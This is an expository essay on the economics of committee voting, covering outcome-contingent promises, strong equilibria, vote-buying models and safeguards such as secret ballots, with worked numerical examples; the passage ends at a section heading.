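Let b be the smallest number of no votes that defeats a proposal, which is the committee's size plus one, minus the quota. In a committee of three, b is 2 under majority rule and 1 under unanimity. By the main theorem, a set of promises is a strong equilibrium if and only if every group of at least b members gets at least as much in total, promises included, from passing the proposal as from defeating it. If all promises fall due only when the proposal passes, the condition is that no such group has a negative total payoff from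 passing it.

This is because a group with a negative total gains overall if the proposal fails. Members who would lose a lot from the proposal can promise benefits to members who would gain a little, so that everyone in the group prefers the status quo. Since the group has at least b members, it has enough votes to defeat the proposal. If the group's total is zero or more, defeating the proposal would make its members give up at least as much as they saved, and they could not make anyone outside the group cover the difference.

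It is enough to check the b members with the lowest payoffs. If their total is not negative, no other group of that size or larger can have a negative total.

By the same theorem, strong equilibria always exist and the proposal passes in all of them. To see that one exists, suppose the supporters fully compensate the opponents, each contributing in proportion to her own valuation. They can afford to because the total valuation is positive. Nobody then loses from the proposal, so no group has a negative total. The proposal cannot fail in a strong equilibrium, because the whole committee could agree to pass it and divide the gain so that everyone was better off.

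The existence of a strong equilibrium is more surprising, because when a group votes on alternatives that differ in many ways, such as how to divide a sum of money, a majority often prefers some other alternative to the one proposed. This instability can prevent the efficient agreement that economists, following Ronald Coase's 1960 article on social cost, often expect from people who can bargain freely. It does not arise in Lazrak and Zhang's model because promises depend on the outcome and members cannot cut them without consent.

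### One opponent with a veto

Suppose a proposal needs the unanimous approval of three members, who value it at −4, 2 and 3. The values sum to 1, so the first best is to pass the proposal, but without promises member 1 vetoes it.

Under unanimity, a single no vote defeats the proposal, so a strong equilibrium must leave every member with a payoff of at least 0. Member 1 needs to receive at least 4. Member 2 can contribute at most 2 and member 3 at most 3, for a total of 5, which is enough. The table shows three ways they can compensate member 1.

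| If the proposal passes | Member 1's payoff | Member 2's payoff | Member 3's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 2 gives 1, member 3 gives 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Member 2 gives 2, member 3 gives 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Member 2 gives 2, member 3 gives 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In every case the committee gains 1 compared with the status quo, and the promises determine who gets it. If the opponent's valuation were −6 instead, the supporters' gains would be too small to compensate her, so the veto would stand, which would be the first-best outcome.

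Any strong equilibrium under unanimity is also one under a lower quota, because a lower quota means more members must vote no to defeat the proposal. The reverse is not true, because under majority rule an opponent without a veto may have to settle for less than full compensation.

### Paying no more than necessary

Some strong equilibria involve strangely large payments. Suppose the members' valuations are −4, 1 and 5 under majority rule, and member 3 promises 6 to member 1 and 1 to member 2 if the proposal passes. The payoffs from passage are then 2, 2 and −2. Member 3 has promised more than the proposal is worth to her, but she cannot cancel the promises without the recipients' consent. To defeat the proposal, she would need the vote of another member, who now gains 2 from passage. Since she loses only 2 herself, no deal between them could make both better off.

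Lazrak and Zhang therefore concentrate on minimal strong equilibria, those with the smallest total of promised transfers. They argue that members will want to promise as little as they can because promises have drawbacks that the model ignores. For example, too many amendments can take a bill away from its original purpose, and promises of future favours create uncertainty. In this committee, the minimum total is 3, all from member 3. At least 2 goes to member 1, and the rest can go to either of the other two.

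In every minimal strong equilibrium, only supporters pay, and benefits move from members with higher valuations to members with lower ones. Nobody pays more than the proposal is worth to her, and nobody who receives a benefit ends up better off than anyone who pays.

### When supporters have to win over opponents

If the proposal would fail without promises, its supporters must promise opponents a total equal to the opponents' combined losses. For example, if three members value the proposal at −2, −1 and 10, member 3 must promise a total of 3, whether the committee decides by unanimity or by majority.

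This is easy to see under unanimity, where member 3 has to give 2 to member 1 and 1 to member 2. Under majority rule, she needs only one more vote, but promising 1 to member 2 isn't enough. The payoffs from passing the proposal would then be −2, 0 and 9, so member 1 could offer member 2 a benefit of, say, 1 if the proposal failed, and both would be better off defeating it. To prevent this, member 3 has to raise the two opponents' combined payoff to 0, which takes 3.

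How she divides the 3 matters less under majority rule. She could give it all to member 1, for payoffs of 1, −1 and 7, or all to member 2, for payoffs of −2, 2 and 7. In each case, one opponent votes yes and the other still loses. To change that vote to no, the losing member would have to offer her colleague more than she would save by defeating the proposal.

| Quota | Benefit to member 1 | Benefit to member 2 | Total |
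|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Majority | Any amount from 0 to 3 | The rest | 3 |

More generally, if supporters are at least two votes short of the quota, they must compensate every opponent exactly. If they are only one vote short, they can divide the same total in different ways, as long as no opponent ends up with a higher payoff than a supporter.

The payments rise as the opposition becomes stronger. If the opponents' valuations were −4 and −3, member 3 would have to pay 7. Lazrak and Zhang connect this to the US Congress, which recently brought back earmarks, funds that legislators reserve for projects in their own districts or states. They note that earmarks returned while Congress was becoming more polarised, as their model would predict. But the timing is weak evidence, since Congress may have had other reasons to restore them.

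### When opponents can lure supporters away

Promises can be necessary even if a proposal already has enough votes. Suppose four members have valuations of −5, 1, 2 and 10, and a proposal needs three yes votes. Without promises it would pass 3 to 1, but one more no vote would defeat it. Member 1 could promise to pay member 2 an amount between 1 and 5 if the proposal fails, and both would gain by defeating it. Members 3 and 4 would then lose a combined 12.

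Members 1 and 2 have a combined payoff of −5 + 1 = −4 from the proposal. To keep them from joining forces, the stronger supporters have to promise them a total of 4 if it passes. The next table shows three ways to do this.

| If the proposal passes | Payoffs of members 1 to 4 | Strong equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Member 4 gives 4 to member 1 | −1, 1, 2, 6 | Yes |
| Member 4 gives 3 to member 1 and 1 to member 2 | −2, 2, 2, 6 | Yes |
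| Member 3 gives 1 and member 4 gives 3; members 1 and 2 receive 2 each | −3, 3, 1, 7 | No |

In the first arrangement, all the money goes to the opponent. She still votes no on the proposal, but she would now lose only 1 if it passed, so she will not offer member 2 more than that. In the second, member 4 also pays member 2, who was going to vote yes anyway. The opponent would still be willing to offer up to 2, but member 2 would now lose 2 if the proposal failed. Strong supporters can protect the proposal by giving the opponent less reason to make an offer, by giving the lukewarm supporter more reason to refuse it, or both.

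The third arrangement costs the same but fails because it makes member 3 the weakest supporter. She now gains only 1 from the proposal, so member 1, who would lose 3, could easily get her to switch sides.

Lazrak and Zhang compare the lukewarm supporter to Joe Manchin, a moderate Democrat in a closely divided US Senate. His party often needed his vote, and he strongly influenced the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. The comparison illustrates the idea but does not test it, because the theory is consistent with such a senator receiving concessions or receiving none. In the model, strong supporters never have to pay a lukewarm colleague, since paying only the opponent would also work.

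If member 1's valuation were −1 instead of −5, she could not gain by luring member 2 away, and the minimal strong equilibrium would have no promises. Outcome-contingent promises compensate opponents who lose a vote only if those opponents could otherwise have overturned the result. Even with a valuation of −5, member 1 loses at least 1 after the payments.

### Why similar supporters pay more

Suppose member 4's valuation falls from 10 to 3, so that the valuations are −5, 1, 2 and 3. Members 1 and 2 still have a combined payoff of −4, but members 3 and 4 can no longer solve the problem by promising them 4.

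Member 3 can give up only 1 and member 4 only 2 before their payoffs fall below member 2's, so together they can pay at most 3. If they paid member 1 a total of 4, for example 1.5 from member 3 and 2.5 from member 4, the payoffs of members 1 to 4 would be −1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Member 1 could then lure away member 3 or 4 instead of member 2.

All three supporters therefore have to contribute. The calculation has two parts:

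1. Members 3 and 4 give member 1 a total of 3, which brings the payoffs to −2, 1, 1 and 1. Member 1 and any one supporter still have a combined payoff of −1.
2. Each supporter now gives member 1 a further amount x. Member 1's payoff rises by 3x and each supporter's falls by x, so the combined payoff of member 1 and one supporter rises by 2x. To bring it from −1 to 0, x has to be 1/2.

The supporters contribute 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, for a total of 4.5. The final payoffs are −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Member 2 could receive a benefit in the previous example but has to pay in this one.

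Lazrak and Zhang give a general formula for cases like this, where the strongest supporters cannot afford to protect the proposal by themselves. Every member who pays gets the same payoff, the committee's total valuation divided by one less than the quota. This follows from the stability test, because the b lowest payoffs must sum to 0, which leaves the whole gain to the other members, who number one less than the quota. In the example, two members share a gain of 1, so each gets 1/2.

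The gain from passing the proposal has fallen from 8 to 1, yet the promises needed to protect it have grown from 4 to 4.5. The size of a promise depends on how much the opponents have to lose and how easily they could find allies, so it is a poor guide to how good a proposal is for the committee.

### Getting to a stable set of promises

A strong equilibrium is an arrangement that nobody would upset once in place, but the definition leaves out how a committee finds it. Lazrak and Zhang examine what could happen if members take turns forming blocking coalitions, each time seeking only an immediate gain.

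With valuations of −5, 1, 2 and 10, the committee can reach a minimal strong equilibrium in two steps:

1. Member 1 promises member 2 slightly more than 1 if the proposal fails. Member 2 changes sides and the proposal would now fail. Member 1 would lose just over 1 instead of 5.
2. Members 2 and 4 respond together. Member 4 promises 3 to member 1 and 1 to member 2 if the proposal passes, and member 2 promises to return member 1's benefit if it fails. The proposal would pass again, with payoffs of −2, 2, 2 and 6.

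Member 2 goes from just over 1 to 2, and member 4 goes from 0 to 6. No coalition can then upset the result. Member 1 never pays anything, but her loss is smaller than if she had made no offer.

A sequence like this exists whenever the strongest supporters have enough to make the necessary promises. If the proposal would fail without promises, the committee can reach this outcome in one step. But other sequences may lead to different outcomes or keep reversing the decision with smaller and smaller offers. The model includes no reason why a committee would choose a sequence that ends well.

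### If members can hide how much they care

Members in the model know exactly what every outcome is worth to everyone else. Without this knowledge, they would have reason to mislead one another. In the unanimity example with valuations of −4, 2 and 3, the opponent could claim to need 5. Each supporter could claim to care less than she does, so that the other would pay more. If member 2 said the proposal was worth 1 to her, and member 3 said 2, their combined offer of 3 would be too small to make up for the opponent's loss of 4, and a worthwhile proposal would fail.

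Members who are asked to report their intensity are all tempted to exaggerate it. Having to pay removes this temptation for members who want to change the outcome, but it gives them a reason to understate their intensity. So if a member promises 2, the outcome is probably worth at least 2 to them, and it may be worth much more.

In *Why Voting?*, Drexl and Kleiner study committees whose members know only their own valuations and can pay money. They look for strategy-proof rules that treat members alike, need no outside money and leave members willing to take part. Under these conditions, any payments that keep members honest have to leave the committee, because returning even part of them would require an outside subsidy in some cases.

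To see the cost, suppose three members value a proposal at −3, 2 and 2. The committee passes it if the reported total is positive, and a member whose report changes the result pays the net loss this causes the others. Without member 2's report, the total would be −3 + 2 = −1 and the proposal would fail. Her report makes it pass, at a net loss of 1 to the others, so she pays 1. Member 3 pays 1 for the same reason. The committee gains 1 from the proposal but loses 2 in payments, whereas majority rule would have passed it without any payments.

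This example is unusually bad for payments, but Drexl and Kleiner reach a similar conclusion about how payments perform on average. For a broad class of distributions that they call regular, the best rule of this kind is a vote with a suitable quota and no payments.

Payments can still be useful when valuations are private. Lazrak and Zhang note that schemes from the 1970s achieve the first best without wasting money if honesty only has to be a member's best choice on average, given what she expects of the others. But a committee would have to adopt such a scheme in advance and know how likely different valuations are. Free bargaining over promises does not produce such a scheme by itself, so their result applies best to small groups whose members already know one another's priorities well.

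### Enforcing promises and transferring benefits

A supporter who has promised a favour no longer needs her colleague's vote once the proposal has passed, so she may be tempted not to deliver. The risk depends on the kind of benefit. An amendment needs no separate enforcement, because it becomes law as part of the bill. The same is true of a bankruptcy plan, in which creditors who vote yes receive better terms than they would expect from a court. Members could also deposit money with a third party. A promise to support a colleague's project next year, however, depends on reputation.

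Lazrak and Zhang suggest that smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, could help. Some online organisations that vote on how to use shared funds already write their rules this way. Such a contract could hold a promised sum and release it only if the proposal passed. It would have to bind members as soon as they made a promise, because withdrawals before the vote are enough to cause the unravelling.

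The model assumes that benefits keep their full value when they are transferred. If some value is lost, promises may fail to reach the first best. In the unanimity example, the supporters can give up at most 5 and the opponent needs 4, so a deal becomes impossible if more than a fifth of the value is lost. With valuations of −2, −1 and 10, member 3 could compensate both opponents even if 70 percent of what she gave up never reached them.

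Losses of this kind are more likely with favours and amendments than with money. But with money, a rich member may be willing to pay 10 for an outcome that matters less to her than to a poor member who can offer only 3. The promises would then lead to the option that members would pay most for, which may not be the one they care about most.

### If members cannot coordinate

Strong equilibria must withstand changes by groups of any size, so members can also form such groups to reach a better outcome. In an earlier version of their paper, Lazrak and Zhang also studied members who can only act alone, assuming that they can add promises but not withdraw them.

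Inefficient outcomes can then be stable. If the members value the proposal at −4, 2 and 3 and approval must be unanimous, neither supporter would pay the opponent 4 alone, because the proposal is worth less than that to each of them. If neither expects the other to contribute, both may keep promising nothing, and the opponent vetoes the proposal. In general, a committee can keep rejecting a worthwhile proposal if the keenest supporter cannot afford to win over enough opponents alone.

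Outcome-contingent promises make it easier to go first. If member 2 promises 1.5 and nobody joins her, the proposal fails and she owes nothing, so promising is much less risky than paying in advance. Once she has promised, member 3 needs to add only 2.5 to secure an outcome worth 3 to her.

Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, give a stronger reason to doubt that binding promises lead to efficient results. They study people who can promise one another payments that depend on what each person does. In their example, two people can each contribute to a shared good at a cost of 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each person, and a second adds 3 for each. If both contribute, each gains 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. But if only one contributes, she loses 1 and the other gains 4, so without promises neither contributes.

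Suppose each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing. Neither can then gain by holding back, so both contribute. But one of them can do better by instead promising to pay the other slightly more than 1 for every contribution, including her own. Contributing then becomes too expensive for her, while the other person still has a small incentive to contribute. She ends up with almost 3 instead of 2, but the combined gain falls from 4 to 3.

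The people in the example miss the efficient outcome because each chooses promises that help herself, without regard to the combined gain, even though everyone is fully informed and keeps their contracts. Jackson and Wilkie find that this problem is more serious with two people than with three or more, so it is less worrying for a committee. Their promises also depend on individual actions, while Lazrak and Zhang's depend only on the result of the vote. Still, Jackson and Wilkie's example shows that free and binding contracts are not enough to guarantee efficiency.

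A related scheme suggests that members may not need to negotiate as a group. In *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (Heitzig, 2025), each person can commit to a contribution that depends on what the others contribute. For example, a country could promise to cut its emissions by a certain amount if others cut theirs. If only individuals can change their commitments, any outcome that leaves everyone at least as well off as before can be stable, even if it is inefficient. If groups can change theirs together, the only stable outcomes are those in the core. These outcomes are always efficient, and no group could improve on them for all its members by acting alone.

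Heitzig also shows that people can reach the core by repeatedly adjusting their commitments, without talking to one another. Each person looks for the best outcome that the others' current offers allow, then makes a counteroffer that would leave her at least as well off. A committee might be able to settle on promises similarly, but Heitzig's proof covers contributions to public goods, not votes. The proof also does not guarantee that the core contains any outcomes, whereas strong equilibria always exist in Lazrak and Zhang's model.

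### Who gets the gain?

Even when the total promised is fixed, the model often does not determine how members divide it. In the unanimity example, the opponent receives exactly 4 in every minimal strong equilibrium. Member 2 can pay any amount from 1 to 2, and member 3 pays the rest. Each supporter would like the other to pay more.

If supporters are at least two votes short of the quota, each opponent's compensation is fixed, but the supporters can share the cost in many ways. If the strongest supporters cannot protect the proposal by themselves, as with valuations of −5, 1, 2 and 3, the formula fixes what each of them pays. When there are several possible recipients, it may not fix how much each one gets.

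These differences do not matter for the committee as a whole, because every division leads to the same decision and the same total payoff, but they can matter to individual members as much as the decision itself. Members who disagree about how to share the cost may lose time and goodwill in bargaining, or hold out for a better offer until it is too late to reach a deal. Lazrak and Zhang's model has no deadline and no penalty for delay, so it cannot show how often this would happen.

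## Can promises and bribes be used to push through a harmful decision?

Lazrak and Zhang's promises lead to the first-best outcome because everyone with a stake in the decision can make them, members can act together, and payment depends only on the outcome. If any of these conditions fails, a proposal can pass even though it harms the committee more than it benefits anyone. In the worst case, an outsider can buy such a decision for almost nothing.

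### Paying only for decisive votes

In *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó (2004) gives the example of three neighbours who jointly own a green space. A developer offers a very low price for it and plans to cover it with houses. The sale would leave each neighbour worse off by 1, and it needs two yes votes. Before the vote, the developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus a further 1 if her vote is pivotal. The table shows what a neighbour ends up with.

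| The other two | She votes no | She votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both vote no | 0 | A penny |
| One votes yes | 0 | A penny (loses 1, receives 1 and a penny) |
| Both vote yes | −1 | −1 and a penny |

Voting yes is a penny better in every row, so all three vote yes. Only two yes votes are needed, so no single vote changes the outcome, and the developer owes three pennies for a decision that costs the neighbours 3. A single owner who stood to lose 3 would not have accepted three pennies.

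The neighbours cannot protect themselves by all agreeing to vote no, because each would still gain a penny by breaking the agreement.

Dal Bó proves that these pivotal bribes work in a committee of any size and under any quota short of unanimity. The buyer needs only one more yes vote than the quota, so that no single vote changes the outcome. He can also bribe more members, or all of them, at almost no extra cost, so a lopsided result is no evidence that members wanted the proposal. Under unanimity, every yes vote is pivotal, so the buyer has to compensate every member in full.

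The same method can block a good proposal. In the five-member example, proposal 1 is worth 3 to each of its three supporters and costs each of its two opponents 1. An outsider who opposed it could offer each of two supporters a penny to vote no, plus 3 if that vote was pivotal. The proposal would then fail by four votes to one, so neither vote would be pivotal and the outsider would pay only two pennies. The committee would lose a net benefit of 7.

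To use pivotal bribes, the buyer must be able to see how everyone voted, and members must believe he could pay the large sums he expects never to owe. An earlier version of the paper, *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2000), adds that a buyer may save money if the committee thinks he is richer than he is.

### What simpler offers cost

A buyer who cannot safely explain such a complicated offer might instead make a vote-contingent payment, which rewards a member for voting yes whatever the committee decides, or an outcome-contingent promise. Dal Bó finds that either method costs the developer about 2, because he has to compensate two of the three neighbours in full to make voting yes their best choice whatever the others do.

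This is still less than the harm. A developer who gained 2.5 from the sale would pay 2 and keep 0.5, while the third neighbour would lose 1. So making payment depend on the outcome is not enough to prevent a harmful decision.

The result changes if the neighbours can make promises too. Suppose the developer promises just over 1 each to neighbours 1 and 2 if the sale goes through. Neighbour 3 can then promise neighbour 2 a benefit of 0.5 if the sale fails. Neighbour 2 prefers this to the small net gain she would get from the sale, and neighbour 3 gives up 0.5 instead of losing 1.

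We can extend Lazrak and Zhang's test for a strong equilibrium to this case. Two no votes defeat the sale, so no pair of neighbours can lose from it overall. Each pair must therefore receive at least 2 from the developer. Each neighbour belongs to two of the three pairs, so the developer must pay at least 3 in total. That equals the harm, and a developer who gains only 2.5 cannot afford it.

### When members do not know one another's losses

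*Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2023) shows that vote-contingent payments can be much cheaper if members are unsure how the others will vote. In the paper's example, a proposal needs two votes out of three. If it passes, each member loses an amount between 0 and 1 that only she knows, with all amounts equally likely. The buyer publicly offers a bribe for each yes vote and wants to be certain that the proposal passes.

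If he bribes only two members, each knows that the proposal cannot pass without her. A member whose loss is close to 1 will refuse anything less, so he has to offer 1 to each, for a total of 2. If he bribes all three, each of them may think that her vote will not matter. The smallest bribe that works follows from how often a member expects to be pivotal:

1. Members accept the bribe if their loss is below some cutoff v. Since losses are uniformly distributed, each of the other two votes yes with probability v.
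2. A member is pivotal if exactly one of the other two votes yes, which has probability 2v(1 − v).
3. For a member whose loss is exactly v, the expected cost of voting yes is v × 2v(1 − v) = 2v²(1 − v). In equilibrium, this has to equal the bribe.
4. The expected cost is highest where its slope, 4v − 6v², is zero. This is at v = 2/3, where the cost is 2 × 4/9 × 1/3 = 8/27, or about 0.296.

If the bribe is higher than 8/27, a member at any cutoff below 1 would rather take it than refuse, so no such cutoff is stable and the only equilibrium is for everyone to vote yes. The buyer pays slightly more than 3 × 8/27, or about 0.89. The members together lose 1.5 on average, so a buyer whose gain is between 0.89 and 1.5 can push through a proposal that does more harm than good.

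Members could not do better by using different cutoffs. At a bribe of 8/27, a member whose loss is below 0.30 accepts even if she is sure to be pivotal. Because members know this about each other, none of them can be sure of being pivotal, so those with losses up to 0.42 accept too. Repeating this reasoning raises the limit to 0.51. With a bribe just above 8/27, the limit keeps rising until everyone accepts.

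This depends on losses being uncertain. If everyone knew that each member would lose exactly 1/2, one member could accept a bribe of 8/27 while the other two refused because each knew her vote was pivotal. The buyer would then have to pay 1/2 to two members, for a total of 1.

### What collusion can achieve

The figure of 8/27 already allows for a weak form of collusion, in which members settle on whichever equilibrium suits them best. With a bribe of 0.2, for example, there are three equilibria, one in which everyone votes yes and two in which members use a cutoff of about 0.87 or 0.41. At the 0.41 cutoff, the proposal passes only 37 percent of the time. If members could not coordinate, each might accept a tiny bribe because she expected the others to do so. Coordination therefore raises the buyer's cost from almost nothing to 0.89, but no further, because members have no better equilibrium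 to choose once the bribe exceeds 8/27.

Binding agreements are a much stronger defence against vote buying. In Dal Bó's analysis, members could agree before any offers arrive that anyone who votes yes must pay those who vote no. The buyer would have to cover these penalties, and members could set them high enough to take his whole gain. But members would need enough money to pay the penalties and someone to enforce them. Dal Bó suggests that political parties can partly provide this enforcement, since party discipline makes deals between politicians more credible.

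Adding members is a poor substitute. The next table uses Louis-Sidois and Musolff's formula for uniformly distributed losses.

| Members | Quota | Cost of bribing only as many as the quota | Cost of bribing everyone | Members' average total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.89 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.04 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 1.64 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 1.30 | 4.5 |

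Enlarging the committee from three members to nine triples the harm but raises the cost of guaranteeing a win by less than half. Raising the quota gives more protection, especially if the vote must be unanimous, because every member is then pivotal if the others vote yes.

Voting in turn also makes a small committee more expensive to bribe. With three members, the buyer's cost rises from 0.89 to 1.5, and with nine from 1.30 to 1.80. In committees of more than about 20 that decide by simple majority, voting in turn makes bribery cheaper, because early voters accept bribes and rely on later ones to stop the proposal.

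*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, illustrates the idea with the union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who went to prison for jury tampering. A former associate testified that Hoffa tried to reach as many jurors as possible, offered little, and carried on after one juror had reported an approach. This fits the theory, but the unanimity rule explains it more simply. A federal jury must be unanimous to convict, so one friendly juror was enough to prevent a conviction, and approaching several improved his chances of finding one.

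### Approaching members one at a time

A buyer can also use the order of his offers to make members feel dispensable. In *Sequential Vote Buying*, Chen and Zápal (2021) study a buyer who approaches members in turn and controls the vote of anyone who accepts. He either pays up front or promises a benefit due only if the proposal passes. They assume that members are patient and that everyone knows what everyone else would lose.

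Suppose a proposal needs two votes to pass, and members 1, 2 and 3 would lose 2, 3 and 4 respectively if it did. A buyer who would gain 8 can tell member 1 that if she refuses his offer, he can still afford to compensate the other two for a total of 7. The proposal would then pass anyway, so she accepts almost nothing for her vote. He now needs one more vote, and member 2 also accepts almost nothing because the buyer could otherwise buy member 3's vote for 4.

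If the buyer gains only 4, this threat is not credible, because he would not spend 7 on the other two. He can instead pay up front, giving member 1 the full 2 before going to member 3. If she refuses, he can buy member 2's vote for 3, which is less than the 4 he would gain. Member 3 therefore sells her vote for almost nothing, although she would lose the most.

With promises, he could not do this. If he had promised 2 to member 1, he would have only 2 left to gain from the proposal, so he would give up if member 3 refused. Money he has already paid, by contrast, is gone whether or not the proposal passes, so it does not reduce how much he is willing to pay for the last vote.

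| Buyer's gain | With promises | With up-front payments |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Passes for almost nothing | Passes for almost nothing |
| 4 | Fails | Passes for about 2 |
| 2.5 | Fails | Fails |

The three members lose 9 if the proposal passes, so it is harmful in every case where the buyer succeeds.

In general, unless approval must be unanimous, promises succeed if the buyer gains more than the least opposed members who could make up the quota would lose in total, and he then pays almost nothing. Up-front payments succeed in all these cases at the same low cost, and in some others where he has to compensate the first few members. Chen and Zápal conclude that the buyer is never worse off paying up front. They think legislative leaders may still use promises for a reason outside the model. A legislator can more easily explain an unpopular vote to constituents if the benefit is part of the same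 bill.

The prices are low because the buyer can move on to somebody else. If he had to make promises to everyone at once, a buyer who gained 8 would need to compensate members 1 and 2 in full, at a cost of 5.

Secrecy can hurt or help the buyer. In Louis-Sidois and Musolff's model, his cost rises from 0.89 to 2 when he makes all his offers at once but in private. He cannot prove that he has bribed a third member, and he would save money by bribing only two, so each bribed member assumes that her vote is needed. In Chen and Zápal's model, hidden negotiations can help the buyer because a member who refuses cannot prove to the others that she refused. With private up-front offers and a gain of only 2.5, in one equilibrium members 2 and 3 sell their votes for almost nothing because each believes the buyer could buy member 1's vote instead.

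### Promises made without coordination

Participants can make harmful promises too, not just outsiders. In the earlier example of two people contributing to a shared good, one of them promised payments that raised her own gain to almost 3 but reduced the combined gain from 4 to 3. Jackson and Wilkie show that even when an efficient outcome is stable without promises, allowing people to make binding promises can leave only inefficient equilibria.

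A simple offer to match another person's contribution can lead to an efficient outcome if it is the only kind of promise available. But someone free to write any contract may find one that serves her better at the others' expense.

Lazrak and Zhang reach a different result because they let groups change promises together. In the contribution example, the two people could replace their promises with new ones under which both contribute. They would then have 1 more to share, and could, for example, give 3.5 to the first person and 0.5 to the other, who had received almost nothing. Both would gain, so the wasteful promises would not be a strong equilibrium. Jackson and Wilkie rule out this joint change because in their model each person chooses her promises alone.

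Making promises depend only on the outcome does not guarantee efficiency by itself, as the example of the developer's cost of 2 showed. The people who would lose must also be able to make a counteroffer together.

*Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that when only two people are involved, some kinds of efficient outcome are easier to sustain if they make their promises alternately instead of simultaneously.

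### Rival buyers

Competition makes it harder to buy a decision for very little money. Dal Bó notes, however, that a rival might stay away if entering the contest had even a small cost. Even if both rivals compete, a good decision isn't guaranteed.

Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2008), in *Vote Buying*, study two parties that take turns to raise their offers to voters. In one version, they make outcome-contingent promises. In an example with three voters, Ann prefers party X by 3.1, Bea prefers X by 2.1 and Cal prefers party Y by 5.1. Winning is worth 2.2 to X and 4.2 to Y, and all promises are in whole units. (The names are added here.)

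Y needs Bea's vote, so it promises her 3. X promises her 1, which is enough to keep her because she already prefers X by 2.1. Y then raises its promise to 4, and X raises its own to 2. Y would now have to promise 5, which is more than winning is worth to it, so X wins.

X's victory is the wrong result if we count everyone's payoff, because Cal and Y together would gain 9.3 from a victory for Y, while Ann, Bea and X together would gain 7.4 from a victory for X. Cal has the strongest preference of the three voters, but neither party needs to make him an offer and he cannot make one himself. If he could add 1 to Y's offer of 4, X would have to promise 3 to win, and would give up instead. Ann might then help X in the same way, but Y and Cal could still outbid them.

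In the other version, the parties pay for votes up front. Dekel and colleagues find that voters then tend to receive much less. The losing party must also pay for the votes it bought, so it has more reason to avoid a bidding war. Dekel and colleagues point to historical claims that bribes were small in Britain and the United States before the secret ballot, and to the small price difference between shares with and without voting rights. Either type of offer can lead to an efficient or inefficient result.

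Voters in this model only respond to the offers they receive. With up-front payments, they sell to the highest bidder without considering whether their vote might decide the outcome. The model therefore shows how competition affects the buyers, but not whether voters could protect themselves by acting together.

### Safeguards

The cheapest ways of buying a decision require the buyer to know how individual members voted. A secret ballot rules out pivotal bribes and payments for a yes vote, and raises the developer's cost from three pennies to 2. It still allows outcome-contingent promises between members, because these depend only on whether the proposal passed. The committee should preferably keep the vote count secret too. In an example with seven members and a quota of four, Louis-Sidois and Musolff design payments that depend on the count and reduce the buyer's cost from 4 to 3.86.

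Secrecy has a drawback if members represent other people who might punish them for a bad vote. Suppose each neighbour loses 1 from the sale and would lose a further c if she lost her seat. In Dal Bó's comparison, when a harmful proposal passes, constituents replace the whole committee if individual votes are secret, but only those who voted yes if votes are public.

| Cost of losing a seat | Buyer's cost, public votes | Buyer's cost, secret votes |
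|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |

Secret votes are better protection when c is below 2. Above that, the buyer pays the same either way, but public votes let constituents remove corrupt members and keep honest ones. This assumes constituents can recognise a harmful proposal. If they would reward a member for supporting one, public votes make the buyer's task easier.

Unanimity would protect the neighbours completely, but it would also let a single member block proposals that benefit everyone else. Dal Bó considers a compromise in which members can vote secretly to switch to unanimity after they have heard the buyer's offers. If any one of the three can force the switch, the buyer has to pay the full 3. If all three must agree, he can prevent the switch by compensating one member, which costs him only 1. Letting any member demand unanimity would suit neighbours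 who all oppose the sale, but in a committee with mixed views it would give every member a veto.

A committee that wants its members to exchange promises therefore has good reason to keep individual votes secret, forbid payments for votes, and make promises depend only on the decision. If outsiders can also make promises, members need time to respond before the vote and a way to make joint counteroffers that no member can withdraw alone. Otherwise, a buyer can still compensate a bare majority and leave the rest to bear the loss.

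## How do storable votes and promises compare in the same committee?

In the five-member example, both methods can lead the committee to pass proposals 1 and 2 and reject proposal 3. Both can leave the majority with 15 points and the minority with 6. But the payoffs arise in different ways, and they match only because of the numbers in the example.

We apply Lazrak and Zhang's conditions to this committee one proposal at a time, though they do not analyse it themselves. We assume that everyone knows all the valuations and that members settle on a minimal strong equilibrium.

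### The example with promises

Proposal 1 passes without any promises. To defeat it, the two opponents would need to win over one supporter. She gains 3 if the proposal passes and they lose 2 in total, so they have no reason to promise her enough to change her vote.

Proposal 2 also has enough votes to pass, but the two opponents lose 4 between them and each supporter gains only 2. The opponents could offer one supporter 3 to vote no, which would leave both them and that supporter better off. To prevent this, the supporters must promise the opponents a benefit if the proposal passes. All three supporters are equally easy to lure away, so all three must contribute. By Lazrak and Zhang's formula, each supporter ends up with the committee's total valuation divided by one less than the quota, which is 2/2 = 1. Each supporter promises 1, for a total of 3. This reduces the opponents' combined loss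 to 1, which is no more than each supporter's remaining gain.

On proposal 3, the two sides swap roles. The first best is to reject it, but the opponents are one vote short. They must promise the supporters a total of 3 if the proposal fails, which covers the supporters' whole loss. Paying one supporter just over 1 for her vote would not be enough, because the other two could offer her more to switch back.

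| Proposal | Result | Promises | Majority, with promises | Minority, with promises | Majority, with storable votes | Minority, with storable votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passes | None | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | Passes | Majority gives 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | Fails | Minority gives 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | | | 15 | 6 | 15 | 6 |

(The last two columns assume that the minority wins only proposal 3, which is one of several possible results under storable votes.)

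The two payments of 3 cancel out, so in effect the majority gives up proposal 3, and in return the minority stops trying to split the majority over proposal 2. A systematic minority has no votes worth trading, but it can still bargain because it can make a tempting offer to one member of the majority.

### Why the match is a coincidence

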